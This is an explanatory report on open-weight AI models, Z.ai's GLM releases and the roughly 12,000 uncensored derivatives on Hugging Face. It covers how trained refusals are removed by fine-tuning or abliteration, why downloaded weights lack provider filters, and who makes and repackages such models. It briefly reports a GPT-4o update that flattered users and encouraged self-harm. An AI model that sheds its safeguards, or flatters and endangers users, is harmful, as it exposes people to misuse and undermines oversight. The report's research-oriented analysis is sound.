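# Unrestricted open-weight AI models and their derivatives on public model hubs

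## What is an open-weight model, and what does "unrestricted" mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run on their own computer and alter. The download contains the model's weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model acquired in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the Chinese company behind the GLM series) have all published open-weight models, many of them language models of the kind that runs ChatGPT. People then change the weights and share the results, mostly through Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing models. Many of these changes are routine, such as shrinking a model to fit on a laptop. But people made thousands of the altered copies to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. These copies are often called "unrestricted", which can be confusing because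 people also use the word for models that only cost nothing or have a loose licence.

### Open weights and open source

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. The comparison is fair, though training sets these dials rather than a person. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as open-weight if its weights are free to download, whether or not its training data and training code are available.

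An open-source model must come with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants users to be free to use, study, modify and share a system, and argues that they can't do all four with the weights alone. Under its Open Source AI Definition, a developer must also release the code used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data it can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia and OLMo, from the nonprofit laboratories EleutherAI and AI2, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both.

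The allowance for unshareable data is contentious. Young (2026) reports in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that many developers think a true open-source model must come with its training data. The Initiative answers that such a rule would exclude fields like medicine and leave open-source AI with a tiny niche. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, complained instead that openness comes in degrees, which a single pass mark hides, as ITPro reports in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*.

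Users have been moving towards less open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year in which open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones.

The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters less for altered copies than the argument over it might suggest. The Open Source Initiative complains that weights without data and code limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". Making a model stop refusing is a superficial change in this sense, because it requires little more than the weights. People can therefore make this change to a model that doesn't qualify as open source.

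### Where refusals come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. At the end of this stage, the model is good at continuing text, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant or refuse requests.

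That comes in post-training. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes this stage for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The models went through a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then a large amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. OpenAI wanted the models to follow its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Developers also teach models to refuse at this stage. Bengio and colleagues describe one common technique, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Developers may write attacks on their own models too, and train the models to refuse them.

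A model may refuse to answer a question that it could answer, because pretraining supplied the knowledge and post-training trained it to refuse. Retraining the model or editing its weights directly can make it refuse less often while preserving most of its knowledge. Removing refusals does not by itself add knowledge, so a small model that is poor at chemistry will still be poor at chemistry.

Altering a model's weights is different from jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes the two by permanence. A jailbreak takes some skill to write and the provider may patch it, whereas an alteration to the weights stays in the file and everyone who downloads the file gets it.

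### Two levels of safeguard

Trained refusals are a model-level safeguard. They are part of the weights, so they travel with every copy until someone alters them.

A company that offers a model as an online service adds system-level safeguards: filters that check users' inputs and the model's answers, monitoring for misuse, and rules that the company enforces against accounts. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through the developer's own interface. Every request to such a model is therefore subject to these safeguards. None of them are in the weights. A filter, for example, is a separate program on the provider's computers, so a person who downloads the weights gets the model without it.

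When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the *gpt-oss model card* warned that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that wanted the protections of OpenAI's own products would in some cases have to build extra safeguards themselves. OpenAI has since published models that could help them. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes these as downloadable models that classify content against a written policy. A school, for example, could run one alongside its chatbot, but whoever operates the chatbot decides whether to run it. Casper and colleagues point out that filters are worth releasing with open weights, but that a downloader can easily switch them off.

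The safeguards a user encounters depend on both the model and where it runs. Hosting companies offer open-weight models from their own servers and can add filters. When the same model runs on a home computer, it has only the filters the computer's owner installs, if any.

Open-weight models are also harder to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could delete its own page for the model, but the copies would remain in use.

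### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

A model can be free to download (access), loosely licensed (law) or uncensored (behaviour), and none of these properties guarantees another.

Meta's Llama models are free of charge, but Meta's instructions for *Hugging Face* require a user to sign in, supply personal details, accept a licence and wait for a review that can take a few days. Hugging Face calls a model "gated" when its author has turned on access requests like these. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is not gated, as its *GLM-5.3* record on Hugging Face (2026) shows.

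Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict what they can do with it. Meta published its first LLaMA in February 2023 on terms that, in the Open Source Initiative's reading, prohibited commercial reuse. Young contrasts them with the looser terms of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. gpt-oss is released under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software licence that allows commercial use and modification. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes that model's licence as nearly identical to the permissive MIT licence, with one added condition aimed at businesses that sell access to the model. It is unclear how binding any of these licences are, because the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, a question on which the Open Source Initiative takes no position.

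A model's access terms and licence don't affect what it will answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is free and permissively licensed, but OpenAI trained it to refuse some requests. An uncensored version of Llama would answer most requests, while Meta's licence would still apply to it as much as it did before. Access to uncensored models can also be restricted. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose pages suggested that someone had removed their safeguards, and some were gated, so he needed an account token to read their records. He also notes that when a third party re-uploads a gated model, the new page may offer the same weights without requiring a login.

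"Uncensored" is the better word for the behavioural sense, since nobody will mistake it for a licence term. It still describes only a tendency, because some altered models refuse unsafe requests and ordinary models answer a fair number that they were supposed to refuse. On a set of unsafe prompts, the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

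### Hubs, repositories and model cards

A model hub is a website where people publish and download models. Hugging Face's hub hosts over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face is an American company, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it.

Each entry on the hub is a repository, a folder that holds the model's files and keeps a history of changes to them. One model can fill dozens of repositories, because Hugging Face advises people who make a compressed version to consider giving it its own repository, and several people may compress the same model independently. Any count of "models" on the hub is therefore a count of repositories.

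The first page a visitor sees is the model card, which the uploader writes. It should explain the model's purpose, training and limitations. At the top are structured fields for the licence, the training datasets and the "base model", which on the hub means the model from which this one was made. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that visitors can use these fields to filter models and trace a derivative back to its base model. But the site relies on uploaders to fill them in, and according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, the card itself is optional.

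### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is any model made from another. The most familiar kind is the fine-tune, a finished model trained further on new examples, such as legal documents, fictional dialogue, or answers to requests it used to refuse. An adapter is a cheaper variant that leaves the original weights as they are and stores the changes in a small add-on file.

Other people edit the weights directly, without retraining. The best-known results are abliterated models, whose makers changed the weights to suppress refusals. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, and Sokhansanj notes that it can carry the loosened behaviour of an uncensored parent into a stronger model.

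Quantised copies differ from the other derivatives because their makers want the model to behave as before. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, at some loss of quality. A model with 21 billion weights takes up about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires specialist hardware, but only about 10.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a decent home computer can handle. Many of these copies come in GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes as a single-file format that supports quantised weights and makes large models practical on local machines.

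Hugging Face labels a derivative's relation to its parent as finetune, adapter, merge or quantized. It has no label for a direct edit, so an uploader has to give an abliterated model one of these four labels or none.

### From release to desktop

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, with refusals trained in and most of the numbers already at about 4 bits. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, then uploaded *gpt-oss-20b-BF16*, a 16-bit copy better suited to further training. The copy's page on the hub listed it as one of 447 fine-tunes of OpenAI's model, although its name indicates only a change of number format. The copy had 314,368 downloads in a month and its own derivatives: 27 fine-tunes, 8 quantised versions, 2 adapters and a merge.

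An altered version would enter at this point. Someone who wants a medical assistant and someone who wants a model without refusals can start from the same file, and they publish their results in the same way.

The next step is compression. The GGUF developers' account, ggml-org, offers *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, an ordinary quantised copy. Redistributors, accounts that specialise in repackaging other people's models, offer quantised copies of altered models. More than half of the models Sokhansanj identified were in GGUF format.

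The last step is to open the model in a desktop program such as LM Studio, where a user can chat with it much as on a website. Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* describes a button on the model's page that opens it in the program. Users can also search within LM Studio, which can download any supported model from Hugging Face, according to its guide *Download an LLM*. LM Studio's *gpt-oss* page lists 1.5 million downloads for the 20b model and says it can run within 16 gigabytes of memory. An altered copy in a supported format can be installed with the same few clicks, and once downloaded it needs no internet connection.

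Many users download models from accounts other than the original developer's. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, had the largest share of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. Its share was 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

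## What are the GLM models, and on what terms can they be downloaded?

GLM (General Language Model) is a family of language models from Z.ai, a company in Beijing. Its flagship models are among the most capable that anyone can download, and their licences let people alter them and republish the result. But GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so even a heavily compressed copy is too large for almost any home computer.

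### From Tsinghua University to GLM-5.2

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded the company in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University. Researchers introduced the first GLM in May 2022. Outside China the company called itself Zhipu AI until July 2025, and many reports still use that name. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The company listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange a year later.

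GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025 under the MIT licence. GLM-5 followed in February 2026 and was about twice as large, with 744 billion parameters compared with 355 billion (Digital Applied, 2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters at a time. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all of them loaded.

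Z.ai released GLM-5.1 to paying subscribers in late March and published the weights on 7 April. In mid-June it released GLM-5.2, which can take in a million tokens at once, five times as many as GLM-5.1. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

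Z.ai, a listed company, can benefit from giving such models away because free weights bring attention to a model that most people will then pay someone to run. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, describes the release as part of a wider effort by Chinese developers to win users put off by rising American prices. Z.ai's subscription cost a tenth of Anthropic's premium tiers.

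### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, in controlled environments.

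GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai made all the gains in post-training. The model card lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" among them and says that this ability grew faster than the company had expected. According to Axios, Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so "emergent" is not quite accurate, and only the size of the improvement could have been a surprise.

Sources disagree about when the weights became available, but Z.ai probably uploaded them on 25 August and opened them to the public on the 28th, exactly two weeks after the launch. The Italian firm noze, in *GLM-5.3*, says that the weights arrived on the 25th, three days early, and the hub's record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai created the repository that day. But an uploader can keep a repository private until release, and the Chinese technology site IT Home, in its own *GLM-5.3* report of 29 August,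 says that Z.ai had announced the download the night before.

The German site KIberblick says in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Some early users complained that the model refused more than GLM-5.2 had, though they couldn't tell whether the extra two weeks were responsible. In any case, Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the weights. A head start for defenders is more durable. According to Z.ai figures reported by SemiAnalysis, the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Developers could begin fixing these before the public had the model.

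DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company that intends to publish its weights can only restrict access temporarily.

### GLM-5.4 and what comes next

Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.4, which it opened to subscribers on 23 November 2026 without publishing the weights. It planned to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026). Developers got API access on 2 December at the previous model's price (IT之家, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*, 2026). GLM-5.3 was therefore still the newest downloadable flagship when GLM-5.4 launched.

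GLM-5.4 saves memory by running some of its layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. The next model, GLM-5.5, may need far more memory. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that Z.ai's management expected to launch it in December with about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up 1,500 GB, as much as GLM-5.3 does at 16 bits.

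### Two models with nearly the same name

Sources disagree about GLM-5.3's size and licence, mostly because of a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights Z.ai published in the same week. Some give GLM-5.3 about 743 billion parameters and others 320 billion, and some say it has an MIT licence while others say it doesn't.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 753.3 billion | 321.3 billion |
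| Licence | GLM-5.3 License | MIT |
| Weights released | 28 August 2026 | 27 August 2026 |
| Downloads by 2 September | 94,403 | 441,348 |

Flash had already been popular under the name "Ox Alpha". Z.ai had offered it free on hosting sites without saying who made it, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe users guessing for days that it was another company's model with over a trillion parameters.

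Sources also differ slightly on the larger model's size. Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion parameters, and the hub's record gives an exact count of 753,329,940,480. Reports of 743 to 745 billion refer to the base that GLM-5.3 shares with GLM-5.2. These lower figures probably leave out the final layer listed in the hub's record, which has parts that models use to predict several tokens ahead. The difference of about 10 billion is roughly the size of one layer. The downloaded files include that layer, so 753 billion is the number to use when estimating memory.

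The hub lists the licence for the full-size GLM-5.3 as "other", with the name "glm-5.3", so the model is not under MIT. GLM-5.2 and earlier models were under MIT. *Model licenses*, a legal page from the small hosting company Zro, prints the MIT text for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

### What the licence allows

The change of licence matters very little to someone who makes derivatives. According to noze's reading of the full text, the GLM-5.3 licence keeps MIT's permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, and adds an explicit right to fine-tune it and produce derivative works. MIT's only requirement is to include the copyright notice and licence text with every copy.

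The condition Z.ai added applies to a company that sells access to models and whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review involves. The licence exempts companies that only build the model into a finished product or pass requests on to another host.

According to IT Home, Z.ai's Li Zixuan said a company above the threshold needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 as a service to others. The clause that Brand and Lambert reproduce is a little broader. It requires the review before such a company uses the model "or its derivative works for any commercial purpose", so a large cloud company could not avoid the review by hosting an altered copy. Brand and Lambert also note that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which leaves some companies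 unsure whether the rule applies to them.

Amazon, for example, is far above the threshold. Its Bedrock service began offering GLM-5.3 in October and shares revenue with Z.ai based on usage, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The clause therefore gives Z.ai some bargaining power over the few companies that could most easily undercut its own hosting business.

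Under the clause, an individual can still remove GLM-5.3's refusals, post the result on a hub and charge for it without a security review, as long as they keep the notices. Labeling the result MIT would be inaccurate, because the $10 billion condition also covers derivatives. Derivatives of GLM-5.3-Flash don't have this labeling restriction.

### How much memory GLM-5.3 needs

The size of a model's weights in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. GLM-5.3 comes to about 1,507 GB at 16 bits, 753 GB at 8 bits and 377 GB at 4 bits. Z.ai's main release stores nearly all of its weights at 8 bits and takes up 756 GB. The company also published a 16-bit copy.

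Unsloth offered smaller copies on the day of the release. KIberblick lists their sizes, from which one can work out how many bits each copy really uses:

| Version | File size | Average bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 1,508 GB | 16.0 |
| 8-bit | 801 GB | 8.5 |
| 4-bit, larger | 467 GB | 5.0 |
| 4-bit, smaller | 365 GB | 3.9 |
| 2-bit | 254 GB | 2.7 |
| 1-bit | 217 GB | 2.3 |

The "1-bit" copy averages 2.3 bits because the label describes only its most compressed parts. Makers of quantised models usually keep the more sensitive layers at higher precision, and the file must also hold scaling factors that turn the shortened numbers back into usable ones. Even so, 2.3 bits is severe compression, and KIberblick expects a clear loss of quality.

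An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 4 GB of memory for its weights, which fits on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 at the same precision needs 94 times as much. A running model also needs memory for the conversation. CloudPrice's *GLM-5.3* page estimates 1,808 GB for the 16-bit version, a fifth more than the weights alone.

KIberblick calculates that an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, has just enough memory to load the 467 GB copy, leaving less than 45 GB for everything else. GLM-5.3-Flash is more practical, but by the same arithmetic it needs about 161 GB at 4 bits, which is still far more than a normal desktop has.

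Size also limits who can make derivatives. Compressing a model takes fairly little computing power, but retraining one usually takes several times the memory needed to run it. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantised versions but only 3 fine-tunes. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-20b had 447 fine-tunes, although people had had more time to make them.

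### Renting and hosted access

People who can't buy the hardware can rent it. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, a common configuration in data centres, have a total of 1,128 GB of memory, enough for Z.ai's 8-bit release. On the day the weights came out, Spheron, which rents out such machines, published a guide to running GLM-5.3. A customer who rents a bare machine can load any version, including one that doesn't refuse requests, though the rental company's terms of use still apply.

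Hosted access is much cheaper but gives the user less control. Most of the companies that CloudPrice lists, including Z.ai, charge $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so an ordinary conversation costs a few cents at most. The host chooses which version to run and applies its system-level safeguards.

KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone with the hardware for a 217 GB file could also have afforded $20 for access to a commercial model. That is true of buying a machine but takes too little account of renting one by the hour. The article also concedes the main advantage of a private copy, which is that no provider can block its user.

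### GLM among other open models

At its release, GLM-5.3 tied for first place among open-weight models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IT Home, both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and is published by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 is much smaller than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Yicai's *GLM-5.3*, so it would need about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

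Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with its Chinese rivals in more detail, and their ranking varies by test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max all scored between 86.6 and 88.3. GLM-5.3 led on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis ran itself, with 1,769 points against 1,739 for Qwen, 1,682 for Kimi and 1,590 for DeepSeek. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, it scored below Kimi and DeepSeek. Z.ai chose which benchmarks to include, so the safest conclusion is that the four models are close.

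Their terms differ more. Brand and Lambert observe that the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive during 2026 while Western ones became less so:

- Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to the model or fine-tunes it for others.
- MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, needs an agreement above a revenue threshold and has a list of prohibited uses.
- Alibaba published its largest Qwen model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under a custom licence.
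- Google and Meta switched their open models to Apache 2.0.

American open models therefore tend to have looser terms, but the strongest open models are Chinese. This combination has caused much of the current argument in Washington over whether to restrict them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, depending on the measure.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
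| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier tests | Open models of January to September 2025, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmarks | about 3 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general benchmarks | about 6 months |

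The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far an open model lags by counting the months between its release and that of the closed model whose results it matches. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

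So AISI got two different answers for the same model. Long attacks require planning as well as cyber skill, and AISI can't tell which of the two GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled. AISI treats the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag.

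Epoch AI, a research group, also measured cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its own figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match them. After such an advance, the lag grows by a month every month until an open model catches up, so Epoch AI's estimate could be longer than the July one even if open models hadn't slipped.

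Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used Artificial Analysis's general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). These scores cover many abilities besides cyber, and a developer can be close to the leaders on coding or office work while trailing on exploits. Raschka also compared a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best publicly available closed models. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between open models and the best models in existence is larger.

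Cyber defenders have roughly those 4 to 7 months to prepare before a similar ability appears in a form that anyone can alter. But the estimate comes from models that need a data-centre machine or a very expensive desktop, and someone limited to a 4 GB model on a laptop is further behind.

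## How many uncensored derivatives are there, and who spreads them?

In March 2026, Hugging Face held roughly 12,000 repositories of language models altered to stop refusing requests. Fewer than 3,500 of these were original alterations. Most of the others were compressed copies, and three accounts had made about half of those copies. The total has almost certainly grown since, but nobody has published a comparable count.

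Uncensored language models are still a very small part of Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. About one in 220 held an uncensored language model.

### How researchers counted them

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large census, reported 11,598 uncensored models on a hub that held more than 700,000 models in June 2024. Comparing the two numbers is slightly misleading because the researchers examined only 17,104 models. They found most of these by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", and the rest by searching for the names of 41 well-known models.

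The researchers couldn't test every model, because each takes at least ten minutes to install. They couldn't rely on model cards alone either, because many don't say whether the model refuses any requests. They therefore also used information about how the models are related. They drew a graph of models and training datasets, with a link wherever someone made one from another. Starting from 2,436 models and 171 datasets with known labels, they trained a neural network to label the rest. The network combines a model's own card with information about its neighbours in the graph, so it can identify an uncensored model with an uninformative card if the model has an uncensored parent and harmful training data.

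Among the labelled models, 98.85% of those the network classified as uncensored really were, compared with 82.6% for a plain keyword search. The researchers also tested 84 of the models they had classified as uncensored with harmful prompts, and judged that all 84 were uncensored. The network is probably less accurate on ambiguous models, because the labelled ones were easy to classify. Most of the uncensored ones were described that way on their pages, while the censored ones came from established organisations that described their safety training.

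The study's definition of an uncensored model is a bigger problem than the network. Lin and colleagues count any model without working safeguards, whether someone removed them or the model was never trained to have them. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that its developer never trained to refuse. Five of the ten most downloaded are plain pretrained models, and by the study's average they received about 28% of all recorded downloads. Those downloads aren't evidence of demand for altered models. The list can also include compressed copies of pretrained models, so 11,598 overstates the number of deliberately altered models by some unknown amount.

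10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, used a narrower definition. 10a Labs, a threat-intelligence company, wanted only models whose safeguards someone had removed on purpose. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories comprised:

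- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards, which aren't models

10a Labs ran GPT-5 once, had no people check the results and didn't estimate its error rate. In the earlier study, Lin and colleagues used an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, to classify models from their metadata, and about 88% of those it labeled uncensored really were. If GPT-5 was no more accurate, around 1,400 of the 12,360 repositories don't belong in the count. GPT-5 probably did better because it is a much stronger model, but 10a Labs also gave it messier material. The search would also have missed any uncensored model with an innocuous name and an empty card.

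Journalists have used the simpler method of searching the hub for a label. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a popular abliteration tool. Anyone can quickly repeat such a search, but the result depends on how uploaders label their models.

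| Count | Date of the data | What it includes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately altered models, their copies, and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

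### Why the totals differ

The two largest totals are similar mostly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues stopped counting eight months earlier, included models from 2022 and 2023, and used the wider definition. They found 872 new uncensored models in March 2025. If people had kept publishing at that rate, the same method would have found a total of about 18,500 by March 2026.

The total depends most on whether copies are counted. If one person alters a model and four others post compressed versions of it, that can correctly be counted as one original or five repositories. Compressed copies make up 75% of Lin and colleagues' total and 66% of 10a Labs'. Without the copies and the datasets, the totals fall to 2,951 and 4,018. Even these are not counts of distinct models, because several people often alter the same base model in much the same way.

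The choice of search keywords affects the journalists' figures most. "Abliterated" describes models uncensored by one particular method, which until recently wasn't the usual one. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues could attribute 1,620 models to training on uncensored data and only 548 to abliteration. A search for "abliterated" would miss most of the first group. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which searched model pages for a broader set of terms, counted 8,608 repositories in September 2025.

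The July figure is the newest with a clear date, but comparing it with NPR's doesn't give a growth rate because the two searches probably worked differently. A search for three labels in July should have found far more models than a search for one label in May, but it found only about 500 more. An online catalogue of abliterated models, updated hourly, lists many more, over 15,000 from more than 3,600 authors. It includes repackaged copies, so it is comparable to 10a Labs' 12,360, not the 3,471 originals.

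### What changed after November 2025

The number of uncensored models was rising quickly long before anyone automated their production. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones published in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, a twentyfold increase in under two years.

NPR's tenfold increase since 2024 is less informative than it looks because the research behind abliteration first appeared that year, so the label started from almost nothing. Some of the increase must also come from people who switched to abliteration from older methods. Still, abliteration has become the main method. Abliterated models now outnumber all other uncensored models on the hub, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha whose work NPR cites.

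In November 2025, an automated tool made it possible to abliterate a model without understanding its internals. 10a Labs, which has the best evidence on what followed, found that producers went from publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

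The timing strongly suggests that the tool was responsible for much of this. No models made with the tool appeared in October, but 132 appeared in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. In early 2026 the share was 54%. The hub's general growth isn't enough to explain the jump. Hugging Face had 1.88 million models in August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, so the hub grew by about 42% in the six months to February. The number of uncensored originals grew by around 77% in four and a half months.

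But the tool doesn't account for all of the increase. If it produced 54% of 338 models a month, then about 155 a month came from other methods, which is well above the earlier average of 89. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Growth was already under way. An average over 22 months hides any upward trend, so the rate just before the tool appeared was probably higher than 89.
- Some producers don't say which tool they used. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in 21% of originals, and another 17% were abliterated with no particular tool named.
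- Developers kept releasing new base models, and each release gives people something new to alter.

It is also hard to say how many of the tool's users would have altered a model anyway. Some surely switched from a slower method. The November figures suggest that switching wasn't the main effect, at least at first, because producers still published 106 originals by other or unknown means that month. But a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't settle the question, and 10a Labs had only a few months of data after the release.

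Users of the tool also made more models each, averaging 4.6 compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Just under half of them stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people using fine-tuning methods. This may be because an easier process leads people to make more models, or because enthusiasts are the first to try a new tool.

More original uncensored models don't necessarily lead to more use. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, months before the tool existed.

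### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs distinguishes producers, who modify models to stop refusing requests, from redistributors, who compress the modified models to run on ordinary computers. It found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, so there are about 1,800 accounts in all.

Most producers (61%) published a single uncensored model, but 22 accounts made 31% of all originals, or about 49 each. The account huihui-ai published 192, and another producer used the automated tool to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

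Redistribution is much more concentrated:

| Account | Compressed copies of uncensored models | Share of all such copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% |

The top three accounts made 52% of the copies. The concentration may be even greater, because the owner of the RichardErkhov account claims to belong to "Team mradermacher". The RichardErkhov and mradermacher accounts together made 40% of the copies.

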